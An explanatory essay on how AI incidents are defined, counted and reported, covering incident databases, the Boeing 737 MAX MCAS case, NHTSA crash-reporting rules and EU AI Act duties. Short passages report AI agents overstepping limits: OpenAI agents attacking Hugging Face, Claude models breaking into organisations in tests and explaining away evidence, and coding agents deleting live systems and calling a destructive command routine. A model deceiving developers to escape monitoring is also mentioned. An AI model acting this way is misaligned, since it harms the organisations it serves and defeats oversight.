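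Incident records can also include events that don't meet the definition of an incident. In December 2025 a small aircraft lost cabin pressure and an automatic system landed it safely. The OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025) lists this as an AI incident, because the model that classified it applied the definition as if it covered events where AI led to harm "or its prevention", a phrase the definition does not contain.

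The totals reported for AI incident databases count different things. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) gives 905 incidents for AIAAIC and 657 for AIID on the same day in May 2024. Two months later, *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) put AIAAIC's collection at more than 1,500, but that figure covered "incidents and issues". In May 2026, AIID's founder, Sean McGregor, gave a talk called *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. That number refers to source documents, and one incident can have dozens of them.

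A single record can also represent one victim or thousands. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched AIID for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Their estimate of the harmful conversations behind those records rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Of the 12 records, six described individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of which drew on OpenAI's own statement about its users.

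### One aircraft in three records

The Boeing 737 MAX is a borderline case under these rules. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

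Boeing calls MCAS a "flight control law", an engineering term for a fixed relationship between what the sensors read and how the controls move. Under the EU guidelines, MCAS would probably count as ordinary software, because people wrote its rules and it did not learn from examples.

The AI Incident Database has listed the Lion Air crash almost from the beginning, as *Incident 3*. The entry alleges that Boeing "developed and deployed an AI system", but an annotator noted on the same page that it is unclear whether MCAS used machine learning or "sophisticated rules". Under the database's instructions, annotators answer "maybe" when they can't distinguish AI from an automated or rule-based system. Someone added the Ethiopian crash to the same page as a "variant", the database's word for a similar event with the same system and causes, so the two crashes share one incident number.

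The OECD's monitor has at least two entries on the 737 MAX, but neither corresponds to one of the crashes. *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020) came from news in February 2020 that prosecutors were asking whether Boeing staff had misled regulators. *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) came from a June story about test flights. Counting by date would give two fatal AI incidents in 2020, a year in which no 737 MAX crashed. AIID's guide forbids separate entries like these because a later lawsuit or investigation belongs with the original event.

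The monitor's machine-written reasons for classifying MCAS as AI are weak. One is that the system "makes automated decisions based on sensor data", which is also true of a thermostat. AIAAIC's scope includes automation, which MCAS plainly was, so AIAAIC can record the case without deciding whether MCAS was AI.

For the people on those flights, whether MCAS was called "AI" mattered far less than whether it was called a new function. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft describes, in a section headed "A Plan to Downplay MCAS", how Boeing staff worried in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, the speed trim system. That description was accurate, and *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX*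 (2020), a report to the US Federal Aviation Administration, also describes MCAS as part of the speed trim system. But the description made the software sound familiar, and the Lion Air pilots' flight manual did not explain MCAS.

### The same ten failures, counted three ways

Suppose a city has ten failures in a year. Four come from learned models, three from rule-based programs, and three are mistakes that employees made while using an AI tool, such as a lawyer who filed an AI-written draft without reading it. Investigators record one main cause for each:

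| Recorded cause | Learned models | Rule-based programs | Employees using an AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad training data | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Out-of-date information | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Invented answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| User error | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The city also makes 100,000 decisions a year with this software. Learned models make 20,000, rule-based programs make 60,000, and employees make 20,000 with an AI tool. Three reasonable inclusion rules give three different pictures:

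| What counts as an incident | Incidents | Leading cause | Per 100,000 decisions of all kinds | Per 100,000 decisions the rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of learned models | 4 | Bad training data (2 of 4) | 4 | 20 |
| Failures of any automated system | 7 | Out-of-date information (3 of 7) | 7 | 8.75 |
| Those seven, plus mistakes made with an AI tool | 10 | User error (4 of 10) | 10 | 10 |

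A mayor who saw only the narrowest count would pay for better training data. One who saw only the middle count would hire someone to keep the programs up to date, and one who saw only the broadest would send employees on a course. If the city switched from the narrowest count to the broadest between one year and the next, a newspaper could truthfully report a 150 per cent rise in AI incidents.

The last two columns rank the rules differently. The narrowest rule makes the city look safest when failures are measured against all decisions, but most dangerous when they are measured against only the decisions the rule covers, because four failures in 20,000 is a higher rate than ten in 100,000. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes how readily people report failures, how much they use the systems, and how often each use does harm. Separating these requires usage figures, which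 hardly anyone publishes.

The "leading cause" could also easily change, because the investigators had to choose one cause for each failure. They recorded the rule-based program's failure as user error because an official had mistyped a date of birth, but the program accepted the date even though it made the applicant 140 years old. If they had recorded a missing check instead, user error and out-of-date information would be tied at three each in the broadest count.

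The city could avoid most of this by using separate fields to record whether a model learned from examples, whether a person confirmed the output, and how old the information was. Anyone could then apply any of the three rules to the same ten records. *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017), from the United Nations civil aviation agency ICAO, similarly sorts accidents into types such as "loss of control", which fits both 737 MAX crashes however MCAS is classified.

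### Reporting a crash without deciding whose fault it was

Since 2021, a Standing General Order from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if the car's automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Nobody has to decide first whether the automation caused the crash, whether the driver was careless or whether the system is AI.

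The 30-second window matters because driver-assistance systems often switch off just before a collision. Autopilot did so in the Benavides crash, which happened before the order existed. A rule covering only systems that were on at the moment of impact would have excluded that crash. The 30-second rule would have required Tesla to report it, even though the jury later put most of the fault on the driver.

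For Level 2 systems such as Autopilot, a company now has to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital for treatment, if the car struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag deployed. Operators of systems that do all the driving must also report lesser crashes, usually in a monthly report, if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000.

These thresholds date from an amendment that took effect in June 2025. Before then, a Level 2 crash also counted if a vehicle had to be towed away, and companies had one day, rather than five, to report the most serious crashes. The change spares companies some paperwork on minor collisions, but it also makes crash counts from before and after the amendment hard to compare. If 100 crashes a month had qualified under the old rule, 30 of them only because a vehicle was towed, the total would fall to 70 even if cars were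 no safer.

The data has other limitations, several of which NHTSA warns about. Companies often report before they have checked the facts, the same crash may be reported by two companies, and companies can ask to keep some details confidential. NHTSA does not publish the miles driven with each system, so the totals don't give a crash rate. Companies also differ in how they hear about crashes. Suppose two manufacturers each have 50 reportable crashes. One receives data automatically from every car and learns of all 50, while the other relies on customer complaints and hears about ten. The first will look five times as dangerous.

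The order still relies on some classification. It covers systems that control steering and speed together, so it excludes a crash with ordinary cruise control. Because that boundary describes what the system does, an inspector can check it on a test track much more easily than whether a car is "intelligent".

### When the label comes first

The EU's AI Act requires organisations to report a "serious incident" mainly when it involves a system that the law already classes as high-risk AI, so an organisation has to settle the classification before it knows whether it must report anything. Sidhu and colleagues list the harms that count: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The deadline is two days for infrastructure disruption, ten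 for a death and 15 for the other harms.

The provider must then judge causation, because it has to report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that sincerely believes the caseworker was at fault may conclude that no such link exists. Under NHTSA's order, the report comes before any judgement about cause.

If the benefits office's calculator failed, the office would probably not file a report, however many households lost money, because the Act doesn't cover the calculator. The Act covers the risk model, but the cleaner's eleven weeks without payments might still not be reportable. Lost income is not obviously "serious harm to property", so the office would have to find that it had breached a fundamental-rights obligation, and the people who stopped the payments would be the ones deciding whether it had.

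There is a reasonable case for such narrow duties, since regulators need some way to choose what to examine and would learn little from a report of every wrong chatbot answer. But the European definition covers only harm that has already happened, so it excludes near misses, which mature safety systems deliberately collect. Mengesha and colleagues add that the reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. If the same model failed in the same way in three countries, each regulator could treat the failure as a local problem.

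California's law on the largest AI developers covers some events that injure nobody, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. But its clause on loss of control requires death or bodily injury. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so the law would cover their attack only under another clause.

### Why "human error" can end an investigation early

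An investigator traces a harm back through a chain of causes and has to stop somewhere. Stopping at a person is tempting because someone is nearly always near the end of the chain, hindsight shows what they should have done, and retraining or dismissing them costs the organisation little. If the investigator stops there, nobody asks why a single mistake was enough to cause the harm.

According to MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024), Boeing first responded to the Lion Air crash by focusing on the airline's maintenance and suggesting that the pilots were at fault. About eight days after the crash, the company sent airlines a bulletin on how pilots should respond if bad sensor data pushed the nose down, and the next day the FAA required it to revise the flight manual. Those steps left crews to cope with the software, MCAS, which still relied on one sensor at a time. The aircraft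 kept flying until the second crash four months later, after which regulators grounded it worldwide and Boeing redesigned the software to compare two sensors.

The crews' actions were still worth investigating. American and French investigators objected that the Ethiopian report on the second crash had said too little about how the pilots responded. Explaining those responses well means establishing what the pilots could see, what their training had led them to expect and how much time they had, which in turn means examining the design and the manual.

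To get such answers, investigators need people to admit what they did. Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that the reports don't go to the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for an accident or a crime, so calling the system "blame-free" is an exaggeration. The reports reveal mistakes that would otherwise have gone unreported, but because they are voluntary, they can't show how common a mistake is.

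An engineer might let a coding agent run a command she hasn't read, then notice just in time that it would have erased a customer database. If she expects to be blamed, she will say nothing, or perhaps mention a "permissions issue". If she can report it safely, she may add that the agent described the command as a routine clean-up and that she had approved forty others that morning. Her company could act on both facts. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of such near misses with AI. Automatic monitoring can't fully replace such a system. In a study they cite, people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in cloud services for generative AI.

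The engineer's employer also has a reason to stay silent. McGregor observed in the same talk that companies need a catalogue of their failures to improve their products, but that the catalogue can also serve as evidence in a product liability case. Aviation eases this conflict by separating safety investigations from the court proceedings that assign blame. AI developers have no comparable arrangement. AIID has to rely mostly on news stories, which reach it after a company has decided how to explain the failure publicly.

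### Ordinary failures and new ones

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues, argues that people debating AI usually assume that it works. Critics ask whether a system is fair or respects privacy, but not whether it does what its seller says. The paper draws on 283 incidents, by Abercrombie and colleagues' count, and sorts failures to work into four groups. Some systems attempt an impossible task, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others have engineering faults, break down in conditions their designers did not expect, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised.

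If Raji and colleagues are right, much of the remedy already exists in testing, consumer protection and product liability, and nobody has to wait for a special theory of AI harm. Calling a failure an "AI" failure can hide the lessons of those fields. After Amazon's March outage, an investigator who wrote "AI error" might have asked for a better model and left the outdated wiki page uncorrected. Gill's abandoned expert systems had also failed in an ordinary way, when the people who understood them left.

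The argument fits systems that don't work, but AIID also counts incidents in which a system causes harm by working well, such as a fraudster's fake video of a chief executive. The argument fits poorly, too, when a system does the wrong thing competently, like the Claude models that broke into real organisations during tests. Checking the network connection, an old precaution, would have prevented the break-ins, but institutions can't learn from older software how to deal with a program that explains away evidence.

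A finding of "not AI" carries the opposite risk, that nobody connects similar failures in different tools. Amazon attributed Kiro's deletion of a live environment to misconfigured access, and Alexey Grigorev lost his database to Claude Code after a setup mistake on a laptop. If the two events are filed only under permissions and laptop setup, readers could miss that in both cases a coding agent deleted a live system without checking that it was safe. A developer of a third agent could learn from that shared failure before its own customers lost anything.

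An incident record can list more than one cause, so an investigator doesn't have to choose between these risks. They could enter the March outage both as stale documentation and as advice that an AI tool gave without showing how old its source was. The first entry would be useful to anyone who runs a wiki, and the second to anyone who builds such a tool.

### Does a new classification change the repair?

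All this depends on organisations acting on the category they record. They plausibly do, but no published case from 2025 or 2026 clearly shows an organisation choosing a different remedy because it had reclassified a failure as "AI" or "not AI".

Some cases come close to showing that reclassifying a failure changes the repair. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack corrected OpenAI's account of why its agents had attacked, but both explanations treated the event as an AI failure. Anthropic did change its category when it added misaligned behaviour to its diagnosis, but only later changes in how it trains its models could show that this led to a different repair. Amazon kept attributing the Kiro outage to "user error", so the safeguards it added can't show the effect of a new classification.

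Boeing's case is older and more persuasive, because the remedy changed from instructions for pilots to a redesign once attention had moved from the crew to the software. But a second crash had killed 157 people by then, and regulators might have demanded the redesign whatever anyone called the cause. To separate the effect of the crash from the effect of reclassification, a researcher would need failures that were reclassified without a new disaster, with dated lists of repairs from before and after each change. Companies have such lists in their engineering records but rarely publish them.
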